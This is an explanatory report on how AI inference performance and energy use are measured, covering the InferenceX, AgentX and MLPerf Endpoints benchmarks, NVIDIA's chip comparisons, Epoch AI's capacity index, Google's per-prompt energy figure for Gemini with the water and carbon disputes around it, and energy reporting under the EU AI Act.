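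Buyers can reduce the curve to one number, goodput, if they set limits on delay. Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet every limit, such as a first token within half a second and no more than 50 milliseconds for each later one. As the load grows, throughput can keep rising after goodput has started to fall, because the machine accepts more requests than it can finish in time. In the heavier Vera Rubin test, at least a tenth of requests waited 9.2 seconds or longer, so they would not count towards goodput. A company that summarises documents overnight can ignore such limits and choose a machine by throughput.

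### InferenceX and changing software

SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, runs InferenceX, originally called InferenceMAX. Its *About InferenceX* explains that every combination of chip, model, number format and serving software has a public script. The firm runs each script on the real hardware at several levels of concurrency. In the older tests, every request has the same length, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The charts show interactivity, throughput per chip and per megawatt, joules per token and cost per million tokens.

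Each point on a chart links to the log of the run that produced it, so anyone can check the settings. GitHub, the website that hosts the runs, deletes the logs after 90 days, but the results stay in the database. Checking an older point therefore requires repeating the test on the same chips.

The firm used to run the benchmark every night, but there are now too many combinations, so it repeats a test when something in the configuration changes, such as the software version. Such changes can matter more than a new chip. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), published by a venture capital firm, reports that AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per GPU in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May. Three changes to an open-source program made the chip 19 times as fast.

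Software can also make an older chip outperform a newer one. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the program TileRT delivered up to 500 tokens per second per user for the model GLM-5 when a single server of B200s handled decode. This was about three times the speed of the newer GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, running ordinary software. At equal cost per output token, TileRT was up to twice as fast for each user. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimiser, Maxwell, made B200s running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash faster than every comparable published GB300 set-up, with three times the peak throughput of vLLM on the same B200s.

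A chip's first results on InferenceX may therefore reflect immature software more than the hardware. Retesting reduces this problem only for configurations that someone keeps up to date. Two points on the same chart can come from tests run months apart, so readers who compare chips should use the date filter.

### Recorded coding sessions in AgentX

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that imitates a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and repair software). Quilici, Shan and Ibarra write in *AgentX* (2026) that the firm spent more than $3 million on the data and runs the tests on over 1,000 chips.

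An agent works in a loop. It sends the model a request, the model returns a tool call (to open a file, for example), and the agent adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back. Each request repeats nearly all of the previous one. With prefix caching, the server only has to process the new text.

SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes the workload, which comes from 393 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, recorded with the users' consent. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. According to Quilici and colleagues, a server can take over 95 per cent of the input from its cache. At 95 per cent, a server that still has the cache processes about 7,100 input tokens for the median request, while one that has discarded it processes all 142,000, 20 times as many.

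It therefore matters a great deal how many sessions' caches a machine can keep. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which one server with eight B300 GPUs handled 512 coding sessions. When the caches could be kept only in GPU memory, 60 per cent of the prefill work repeated earlier work from the same session. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result and helped SemiAnalysis with the recordings for AgentX, but the way agents work explains why more cache storage would help.

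AgentX replays the sessions with synthetic tokens in place of the original code and prompts. SemiAnalysis kept the recorded length and timing of each request, and passages that repeated in the original still repeat in the copy. Each simulated user starts between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a session and follows the recorded sequence from there, including the pauses while tools run. After a warm-up that fills the caches, the test measures an hour of work at each level of concurrency.

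Because its text is synthetic, AgentX cannot measure the quality of the model's answers, so SemiAnalysis has to check accuracy separately. Speculative decoding would also behave unnaturally on meaningless text, so AgentX fixes the number of drafted tokens that the large model accepts, using a value from another test. The measured speed of a system with speculative decoding therefore depends partly on that value.

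Each simulated user waits for a reply before continuing, so a faster machine processes more requests in the hour and a slightly different mix of them. SemiAnalysis acknowledges this and says the effect is largest at low concurrency. Because users wait, a slow machine also receives fewer requests, whereas in a real service new users would keep arriving and the queue would grow.

### MLPerf Endpoints

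MLPerf Endpoints sends requests through the same kind of network interface that customers use, so it can test a cloud service as well as a machine in a laboratory. MLCommons released a demonstration version in March 2026, with results from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and NVIDIA. Unlike the older MLPerf tests, which have fixed rounds, Endpoints accepts submissions continuously. The early results included the models DeepSeek-R1, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.1 8B (MLCommons, 2026).

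Version 1.0 followed in November 2026. It tests agents on coding and on office workflows, in which many requests share the same instructions and business rules. Submitters run each system at several concurrency levels and publish a result for each level.

NVIDIA (2026) analysed 230 of the benchmark's sessions that had more than ten model responses. The median context (the text the model has to take into account) was about 30,000 tokens at the first response and about 200,000 by the 300th. The later figure describes only the longest sessions, because the others had ended by then.

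This growth uses a lot of memory. In a model that caches as much data per token as Qwen 3 32B, 30,000 tokens take up 7.9 GB and 200,000 take up 52 GB. After loading that model, a B200 would have 114.5 GB left, enough for the caches of 14 sessions at the start but only two near the end. A benchmark with short prompts would not reveal this limit.

Endpoints also checks quality during the speed runs by comparing the model's tool calls and its interpretation of the user's intent with reference answers. A separate test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, measures whether the model can solve whole tasks. These checks discourage submitters from gaining speed by storing the weights at such low precision that the model makes more mistakes. AgentX needs separate accuracy tests for the same purpose.

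### NVIDIA's comparison on Kimi K3

NVIDIA used the Endpoints results to compare Vera Rubin NVL72 with its predecessor, GB300 NVL72, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. It chose one run for each system, each averaging at least 50 tokens per second per user. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the figures above them.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
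| Total output (tokens per second) | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average speed per user (tokens per second) | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| 90th-percentile time to first token (seconds) | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Provisioned power (kW) | 100.89 | 60 |
| Output per kilowatt | 410 | 36.8 |
| Output per GPU | 1,294 | 46.1 |

Vera Rubin's advantage per kilowatt is

*410 ÷ 36.8 ≈ 11*

and its advantage per GPU is

*1,294 ÷ 46.1 ≈ 28*

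The two ratios differ because Vera Rubin has about 3.2 kW of power per GPU and GB300 has 1.25 kW. NVIDIA advertises the smaller ratio, which is more useful to an operator with a fixed electricity supply. An operator who is short of GPUs would care more about the 28-fold gain.

Provisioned power is the supply that an operator sets aside for a system, and a meter could show that the system uses less. This matters here because the GB300 system was handling only one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin was handling 32. Lightly loaded GPUs often draw well below their maximum. If Vera Rubin drew 90 per cent of its provisioned power and GB300 drew 60 per cent, the gain in tokens per joule would be

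*11.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 7.4*

These percentages are only illustrative, but the error is likely to be in the same direction in practice. The provisioned figures give 2.4 joules per output token for Vera Rubin and 27 for GB300. Both are upper limits as long as neither system exceeded its allocation.

Both runs met the minimum speed per user, but they were not otherwise matched. GB300 exceeded the minimum, so it might have handled a few more requests while still meeting it, which would have narrowed the gap. Users of Vera Rubin also waited twice as long for the first token. The speed in the table is end-to-end interactivity. InferenceX has a similar measure, which divides the number of output tokens by the time for the whole request. At 50 tokens per second, a reply of 500 tokens takes ten seconds whether it starts after 2.3 seconds or 4.7. The longer wait therefore affects a person reading the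 reply as it appears, but not an agent that needs the complete reply.

Speeds per user are also easy to confuse because they are calculated in different ways. Dividing Vera Rubin's total output by its 1,024 requests gives 40 tokens per second, 20 per cent below the 50.4 in the table. The 31.9 tokens per second that Nexithon Technologies gives for 1,536 requests also equals total output divided by requests, so it is not comparable with NVIDIA's 50.4.

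When NVIDIA published the comparison on 16 November 2026, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin one, which could still change after review. Nexithon Technologies reports that MLCommons published Vera Rubin results on 23 November, but publication is not verification, so the 11-fold gain is provisional until MLCommons marks the result as verified. Verification may also cover only some of the figures a company advertises. In a July 2026 result from an earlier version of the benchmark, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, labelled its total throughput as verified and its throughput per GPU as unverified.

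NVIDIA gives a much larger ratio for the same two systems on AgentX, based on its own measurements. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. The higher speed probably accounts for part of the difference, since an older system has little throughput left near its top speed. But the models and workloads also differ, so the two results cannot show how much is due to speed.

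### FLOP/s and Epoch AI's index

A chip with far fewer peak FLOP/s can be faster at decode, as the comparison of the H20 and H100 showed. Peak FLOP/s is still the usual data-sheet figure for comparing chips because it needs no test. Analysts also use it to add up different kinds of chip. For example, the research group Epoch AI counts shipments of Google's TPUs in "H100-equivalents".

The links between chips matter as well. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists three speeds for the H100. It reads its own memory at 3,350 GB per second, exchanges data with the other GPUs in its group of eight at 450 GB per second, and reaches GPUs outside the group at 50 GB per second (400 gigabits). Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so they need at least three groups, and some of the traffic has to use the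 slowest links. A rack that connects 72 GPUs in one group can avoid this.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index compares chips by their memory and the communication between chips as well as their arithmetic speed. Nexithon Technologies describes it as a model that estimates how much agent work each chip can handle, with the GB300 as the unit. By the index's estimate, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times the FLOP/s in 8-bit formats such as FP8. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although both are from the same generation.

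An earlier model from Epoch AI shows how such estimates can work. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates how fast a chip can serve a given language model within the limits of its arithmetic, memory bandwidth and network. The calculation tries different batch sizes and ways of dividing the model between chips, and keeps those that give the highest speed per user at each cost per token. The result is a curve of speed against cost, whereas an index with one value per chip has to use a single workload and response speed, or average over several, and that choice affects which chips do well.

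Epoch AI uses the index to estimate growth in the world's inference capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines the index with data on chip sales, in effect multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's index value and adding up the results. Inference capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the total 8-bit FLOP/s of the same chips grew 2.6-fold.

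A simplified example shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the chips in use at the start of the year provide one unit of compute and one unit of inference capacity. By the end of the year, new chips have added 1.6 units of compute, for a total of 2.6. For inference capacity to reach 4.6, they must have added 3.6 units, or 2.25 for each unit of compute. If the true figure were 1.5, capacity would have grown only 3.4-fold:

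*1 + 1.6 × 1.5 = 3.4*

Measured gaps between chips vary widely. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that GB300 NVL72 had up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an eight-GPU H200 system on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times on the larger Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis found gaps of up to 65-fold between the GB300 and the H100, both running in FP8. These are the largest gaps on each curve, and some are per megawatt rather than per chip, so they do not contradict the index's 25. They show that another choice of model or response speed could give a very different weight.

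The same check applies to the estimated benefit of larger groups. Wing cites SemiAnalysis' measurements of DeepSeek R1, in which a B200 generated 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a 72-GPU rack. This 4.4-fold increase is more than twice the index's estimate of 1.9 for the B300 and GB300. Because the chips and workloads differ, the comparison supports the direction of the estimate but not its size.

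The index also holds software fixed, even though updates made one AMD chip 19 times as fast in three months. An estimate of the world's capacity for agent work counts all chips as doing that work, though many of them train models or answer short questions. The 4.6 does not measure growth in the number of tokens that companies actually generated.

Even so, the index is a better guide than FLOP/s to how many agent sessions the world's chips could support, because it takes memory into account. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that inference performance can improve far more than FLOP/s suggests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and estimating supply from FLOP/s alone would make the shortfall look worse. FLOP/s is still the more relevant measure for compute-bound work, such as prefill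 of new text.

### Vendor tuning, missing chips and assumed prices

Chipmakers help to tune the systems in both benchmarks. Quilici and colleagues thank more than 20 AMD engineers and several from NVIDIA for their work on AgentX, and NVIDIA maintains the program that generates the benchmark's requests. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA was also driving the work to define MLPerf Endpoints. A company that helps to design a test may steer it towards workloads that suit its chips. A company with more engineers can also tune its entries better.

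SemiAnalysis replies that its configurations mostly follow the public instructions for vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, so customers can get the same performance. It contrasts this with benchmarks whose participants submit software built specially for the test. The firm also counts more than 70 improvements that contributors made to public software while targeting AgentX. These benefit any operator with a similar workload, and anyone can inspect the request generator's code. The reply is convincing for a buyer who will run the same software this year, but less so for a chipmaker with few engineers, whose hardware may be better than its results. Even AMD had trouble with its software, and in February 2026 SemiAnalysis urged it to make its separate optimisations work together.

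Missing chips are another weakness. SemiAnalysis named Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among its targets when it launched the benchmark, but TPUs were still absent when AgentX launched in August 2026. By late November, InferenceX's list of chips included Google's TPU7x and OpenAI's Jalapeño, but not Trainium. Not every model has necessarily been tested on each listed chip. *InferenceX™ supporters* quotes a Google vice-president who welcomes the benchmark because it shows the cost efficiency of TPUs. Chips can also be missing from MLPerf Endpoints because entry is voluntary, as it is for the older MLPerf tests.

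Cost figures are the least reliable because they combine measured speeds with assumed prices. Suppose one chip costs $3.00 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second, and another costs $2.00 an hour and generates 700. A million tokens cost $0.83 on the first chip and $0.79 on the second. If the second chip's price rises to $2.25 an hour, its cost per million tokens rises to $0.89, making the first chip cheaper. SemiAnalysis publishes separate figures for owning and renting chips, and its dashboard lets users enter their own prices. Koparkar's claim that Vera Rubin lowers the cost of a token 35-fold also depends on the prices NVIDIA assumed for both systems.

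## The energy of one Gemini prompt

Benchmarks such as InferenceX and MLPerf Endpoints test machines that someone is willing to rent out or submit, so they cannot measure the energy used by a closed service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whose machines only the owner can meter. In August 2025, Google became the first large AI company to publish such a measurement together with its method. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps, the company's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. That is 864 joules, or about as much energy as a television uses in nine seconds.

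### From power supplies to prompts

Google did not meter any prompt on its own. It measured the electricity used by the machines behind the Gemini apps and divided it by the number of prompts, in four steps:

1. The researchers listed every model that serves the apps, including the supporting models that classify prompts, rank answers or route requests.
2. They identified the machines that ran each model and collected power readings from the machines' power supply units, for the accelerators and the host computer separately. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it was idle.
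3. They multiplied power by time, and then by the site's PUE to add the energy for cooling and power conversion.
4. They divided each model's energy by the number of prompts it had answered over a day or longer.

The readings come from outside the chips, which avoids the gaps in on-chip sensors. They also capture the load that users created, rather than one chosen for a benchmark.

### The four layers of 0.24 Wh

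| Layer | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share (%) | Running total (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8 | 0.24 |

The full energy figure is 1.72 times the energy used by the accelerators alone. This ratio is within the range of 1.4 to 2 implied by the Michigan group's estimate, and somewhat lower than the factor of 2 that MIT Technology Review applied to the group's measurements.

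The 1.72 applies to Google's buildings, which have an average PUE of 1.09. In a building with a PUE of 1.45, the same computers would need

*0.22 × 1.45 ≈ 0.32 Wh*

per prompt, or 2.3 times the accelerators' part. Anyone who uses 1.72 to scale up a GPU measurement from another company's data centre is assuming that the company cools its machines as cheaply as Google does.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a second figure, 0.10 Wh, to show the result a typical benchmark would have given. It counts only the active accelerators, which lowers the energy per prompt from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, a factor of 1.7. It also covers only the 10 per cent of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Their machines are busier, which lowers the figure from 0.14 to 0.10 Wh, a factor of 1.4. In those data centres, all four layers together use 0.17 Wh per prompt.

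Even the wider boundary leaves out model training, the user's device and the networks inside and outside Google's data centres. Google estimates that the network inside its data centres uses negligible energy for a text prompt.

### Idle time and energy per token

Idle machines add little to Google's figure because a service with so many users can keep most of its machines working. Other owners may use the same hardware much less efficiently. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that an AI cluster's output can vary greatly with how its owner configures and uses it. The institute's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) says that published figures often reflect highly optimised, busy machines, while a company's own servers may stand idle for long periods.

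Suppose an eight-GPU server draws 7 kilowatts (kW) when answering requests and 2 kW when idle. The table shows a day of its operation under three patterns of use, excluding the energy used for cooling.

| | Busy | Quiet | Quiet, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the day spent answering | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Output while answering (tokens per second) | 2,300 | 2,300 | 770 |
| Power while answering (kW) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
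| Average power over the day (kW) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Average output over the day (tokens per second) | 2,070 | 460 | 154 |
| Energy per token (J) | 3.1 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Energy for a 300-token answer (Wh) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 1.4 |

A benchmark that measured energy only while the servers were answering would give the first two the same result, 3.0 joules per token. Over the whole day, the quiet one uses twice as much energy per token. A server with few users also rarely has many requests to process together. The third column includes the effect of these smaller batches, which widens the gap to more than fivefold.

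*GPU power management is a work in progress* (Smolaks, 2025) describes low use and high idle power as common problems in GPU servers. Google's data do not show how much half-empty batches add to its figure for one prompt, because the idle layer covers only the time when a machine has no work at all. Google counts any energy wasted on small batches in the 0.14 Wh for active accelerators.

A personal computer is the extreme case because it usually has one user. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) uses Apple's figures for a desktop computer that draws up to 300 watts and writes about 20 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model. This gives about 15 joules per token, or 2 Wh for a 500-token answer. The true figure is lower because 300 watts is the peak power.

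### What the median leaves out

Google did not meter prompts one by one, so Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models by it. The median they published is the average for the model that served the prompt halfway along this ranking, rather than the energy of an individual prompt.

Suppose a service has three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) |
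|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.2 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.6 |
| Large | 10% | 5.0 |

The halfway prompt went to the small model, so the published median is 0.2 Wh. The average over all prompts is

*0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 0.80 Wh*

which is four times as much, and the large model uses more than 60 per cent of the energy. If the large model's energy per prompt doubled, the median would not change. If some users moved from the small model to the medium one, so that the small model's share fell to 49 per cent, the median would triple to 0.6 Wh.

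Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with many tokens, or on rarely used models, take a disproportionate amount of energy, and these outliers change a lot over time. The median is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary chat message uses. Estimating Google's electricity demand instead requires the average and the number of prompts, and Google published neither. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, identifies the missing total number of daily queries as a major gap in the company's disclosure.

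Google's claim that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year is also about the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. Their list of model improvements includes small models, such as Gemini Flash, trained to imitate larger ones. If the median prompt moved from a large model to a small one during the year, the switch would count as an efficiency gain even if neither model had changed. Google does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the factor of 23 came from such a switch.

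Google did not publish the length of the prompts or answers either. The accelerators' 0.14 Wh is 504 joules, which would be 1.7 joules per token for a 300-token answer and 0.5 for a 1,000-token answer. Without those lengths, nobody can compare Gemini with the open models other groups have measured.

The figure covers only text prompts. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Crownhart that asking Gemini to summarize dozens of books would probably take more energy than the median prompt. The figure also excludes the AI answers in Google Search. Partha Ranganathan, a Google vice-president, explained that people use Search and the Gemini app very differently, according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*.

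### The dispute over water and carbon

Google also reported that the median prompt consumed 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water and caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, both calculated from the energy measurement. For water, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the computers' energy use, excluding the building's overhead, by the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres evaporate per kilowatt-hour.

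Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam objected that Google's estimate of 0.26 mL of water per prompt leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, which reports their criticism, adds that most of a data centre's water consumption comes from its electricity use. Ren called it misleading to compare 0.26 mL with his research's estimate of up to 50 mL, which counts water used at both data centres and power stations. Ren and de Vries-Gao also noted that earlier work used averages, not medians.

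Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replied that Calma's article gives no number for the missing water. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If power stations evaporated three litres per kilowatt-hour, an assumed figure, the median prompt would consume

*0.26 + 0.24 × 3 ≈ 1 mL*

or about four times Google's figure. For indirect water to raise the total to even 10 mL, the low end of the range in Ren's study, the stations would have to evaporate about 40 litres per kilowatt-hour. The critics are therefore right that the two figures have different boundaries, but most of the gap must come from something else. The older estimate was for GPT-3 in Microsoft's data centres, so a less efficient model and service probably explain much of it.

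The carbon criticism concerns Google's use of a market-based emission factor, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys. A location-based factor describes the grids that supply the data centres. Elsworth and colleagues give both factors for 2024, so readers can calculate how much the choice changes the result. They also report emissions of 0.010 grams per prompt that come mainly from making the hardware.

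| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | 94 | 345 |
| Emissions from 0.24 Wh (g) | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Total with hardware (g) | 0.033 | 0.093 |

The location-based total is almost three times the published one. Using location-based figures would also reduce the reported 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt to about 35-fold, because Google's location-based emissions factor fell by only 6 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while its market-based factor fell by 30 per cent. Nearly all of the 35-fold fall comes from using less energy per prompt.

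Ren and de Vries-Gao argue that Google should have published both totals, as is expected under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for emissions accounting. A Google spokesperson told Calma that the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but it declined to answer her other questions on the record. Calma notes that Google's total emissions, by the measure it uses for its climate goals, rose 11 per cent in a year. Emissions per prompt could still have fallen sharply if the number of prompts, or other uses of the data centres, grew fast enough.

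### Other figures for one query

In June 2025, two months before Google's paper, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how OpenAI got the number, which parts of the system it covers or whether anyone measured it. If "average" means the mean, very long queries would raise his figure more than they raise Google's median.

Microsoft has not published a figure for its own service, but its researchers have estimated what a large one would use. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study that has since appeared in the journal Joule, calculated the energy of a query from the speed and power of a server:

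*energy (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)*

An eight-GPU H100 server draws at most 10.2 kW, and about 70 per cent of that when busy. With a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer and an output of 2,300 tokens per second, the formula gives

*1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ (2,300 × 3.6) ≈ 0.31 Wh*

The researchers took the speeds from NVIDIA's benchmarks of fully loaded servers. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times for each model with different answer lengths, power levels and PUEs. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning answers, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, the result was 3.91 Wh.

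The estimate for long answers is probably too low. Oviedo and colleagues had no speed data for answers above 4,000 tokens, so they assumed constant throughput beyond that length. They acknowledge that real systems slow down, as Yang and Armour's tests confirmed. The formula also ignores differences in prompt length, so it would treat a coding agent's request, which has a very long prompt and a short answer, as an ordinary query. Caching would save much, but not all, of the work on such a prompt.

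The simulation does show how far a median can fall below an average. Oviedo and colleagues' total for a billion ordinary queries averages 0.73 Wh each, including a factor of 1.31 for spare servers, networking and uneven demand through the day. Without that factor, the average is 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times the median. When a tenth of the queries are long, the average with the factor rises to 1.7 Wh, although the median query is still an ordinary one.

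| Source | Energy (Wh) | What the figure describes | How the source obtained it | Parts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Average prompt on the halfway model | Meters in production | Accelerators, host, idle machines, building |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | "Average" query | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary | 0.31 | Median of simulated queries | Published speeds and power | Whole server, building |
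| Oviedo and colleagues, long | 3.91 | Median of simulated queries | Published speeds and power | Whole server, building |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.72 | Average of 1,000 requests | Sensors, one request at a time | GPUs |
| Michigan group, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | Median request, about 360 tokens written on average | Sensors, full batches | GPUs |

The first three figures are similar but describe different things, so they do not confirm one another. Multiplying Microsoft's 0.31 Wh by the factor of 1.31 brings its boundary closer to Google's and raises the figure to 0.41 Wh. If Google's prompts were as unevenly spread as Microsoft's simulated ones, Google's average would be about 0.43 Wh, above OpenAI's figure instead of below it. At most, the three figures support an estimate of a few tenths of a watt-hour for a short chat reply from a large, busy service.

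The last two rows are for the same open model, and both count only the GPUs' energy, yet they differ 43-fold. One tester sent one request at a time and the other filled the batch, and the answers may also have differed in length. A gap between two companies' figures could therefore have little to do with their models.

### CLEER's estimates for closed models

According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published a comparison of its models' energy use. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) in September 2026 to try to fill this gap.

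The group measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs with different hardware, batch sizes and serving software. It then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used the open models' measured power to estimate the closed model's energy per token. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies these estimates to the same chat and coding-agent sessions for every model. It also includes the energy used by the host computer and idle capacity, and applies a PUE of 1.45, which the user can change.

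By these estimates, the same task can use more than 30 times as much energy with one model as with another. Each company's most capable models, such as Claude Opus, used nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones, such as Claude Haiku. A typical session with a coding agent used 27 times as much as a typical chat with the same model. Price did not reliably indicate energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five. Sustainable AI Group reports these results in its launch announcement.

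The method's main weakness is that systems that perform alike from the outside can use different amounts of energy. In NVIDIA's comparison on Kimi K3, two systems each gave users between 50 and 56 tokens per second, but one had 11 times as much power set aside for each token. CLEER reduces this problem by testing many configurations and reporting a range, but it cannot determine which configuration a company uses.

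Giving every model the same number of tokens also ignores the wide variation in how much models write for the same questions. CLEER could therefore underestimate the energy per task of a model that uses little energy per token but writes much longer answers.

CLEER cannot independently check Google's figure either. Outsiders cannot measure the energy use of Google's TPUs, so the group starts from Google's published accelerator energy and adjusts it for each Gemini model's observed performance. Any error in Google's figure carries over into the group's estimates. For GPT and Claude, the group has invited the companies to publish their own data if they think its numbers are wrong.

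CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This can be consistent with Google's 33-fold improvement in a year because the two measured different things. Google tracked one product as it changed its models, software and machine use, while CLEER compares the energy per token of models of different sizes, and companies have continued to release large ones.

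### Disclosures since August 2025

At the end of October 2026, Adolf still cited the companies' own figures of 0.24 Wh for Google and 0.34 Wh for OpenAI. Google's figure was by then 17 months old. Its energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before that measurement, so it could have changed a lot since. New models may have lowered it, and longer reasoning may have raised it.

Google has since used its 2025 method to calculate the lifetime emissions of its chips, with data as of January 2026. It reports that its Ironwood TPU is 3.7 times as carbon-efficient as the older TPU v5p, but this is a hardware comparison, not a new energy figure for a prompt. Fowler, Almatov and Fein wrote in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (September 2026) that AI laboratories still offer little transparency about their environmental impact.

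In July 2025, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment that put a 400-token answer from its Mistral Large 2 model at 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and 45 mL of water. The carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but a life-cycle assessment has a wider boundary, and Mistral fixed the model and the length of the answer, which Google did not.

Berget AI, a smaller Swedish provider that runs open models, went further than the large providers in October 2026, when it began showing customers the emissions of each request. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives about 0.4 grams of carbon dioxide for a typical Kimi K3 request in Sweden and 3.2 grams for the same request on identical hardware in Texas. The company uses location-based emission factors, names the model, and calculates each request separately to allow for the time of day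 and any cached text.

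## Energy reporting under the EU AI Act

Google, Mistral and Berget AI chose which figures to publish. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the first broad law that requires companies to record the energy use of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. This duty falls on a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties of these providers began a year later.

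### What the Act requires

Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation for each model, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the computation used for training, the training time and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider who does not know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used (text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

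The Annex does not specify a unit, a measurement boundary, or whether the figure covers only training or also inference. Article 53(5) allows the European Commission to settle such questions in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The delegated act would define measurement and calculation methods so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable".

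Under Article 40, when the Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act, it must also request documents on reducing the energy use of high-risk AI systems and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, quotes this passage and supports a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact.

Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty if their weights and architecture are public, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. People outside the company can measure an exempt model's inference energy, as the Michigan group did, but they cannot measure its training energy after training has ended.

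According to AlgorithmWatch's *Magazine #3* (2023), the European Parliament had wanted the Act to require more, proposing that companies measure the energy and resource consumption of large general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The legal study *AI, Climate, and Regulation* describes how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions, especially those on inference.

### The model documentation form

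The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, written by people from industry, civil society and academia. Its Transparency Chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to keeping a standard form for each model (European Commission, 2025). They must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

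Four items on the *Model Documentation Form* concern time, computation and energy. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can see more detail than the national authorities can.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Training computation | FLOPs, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
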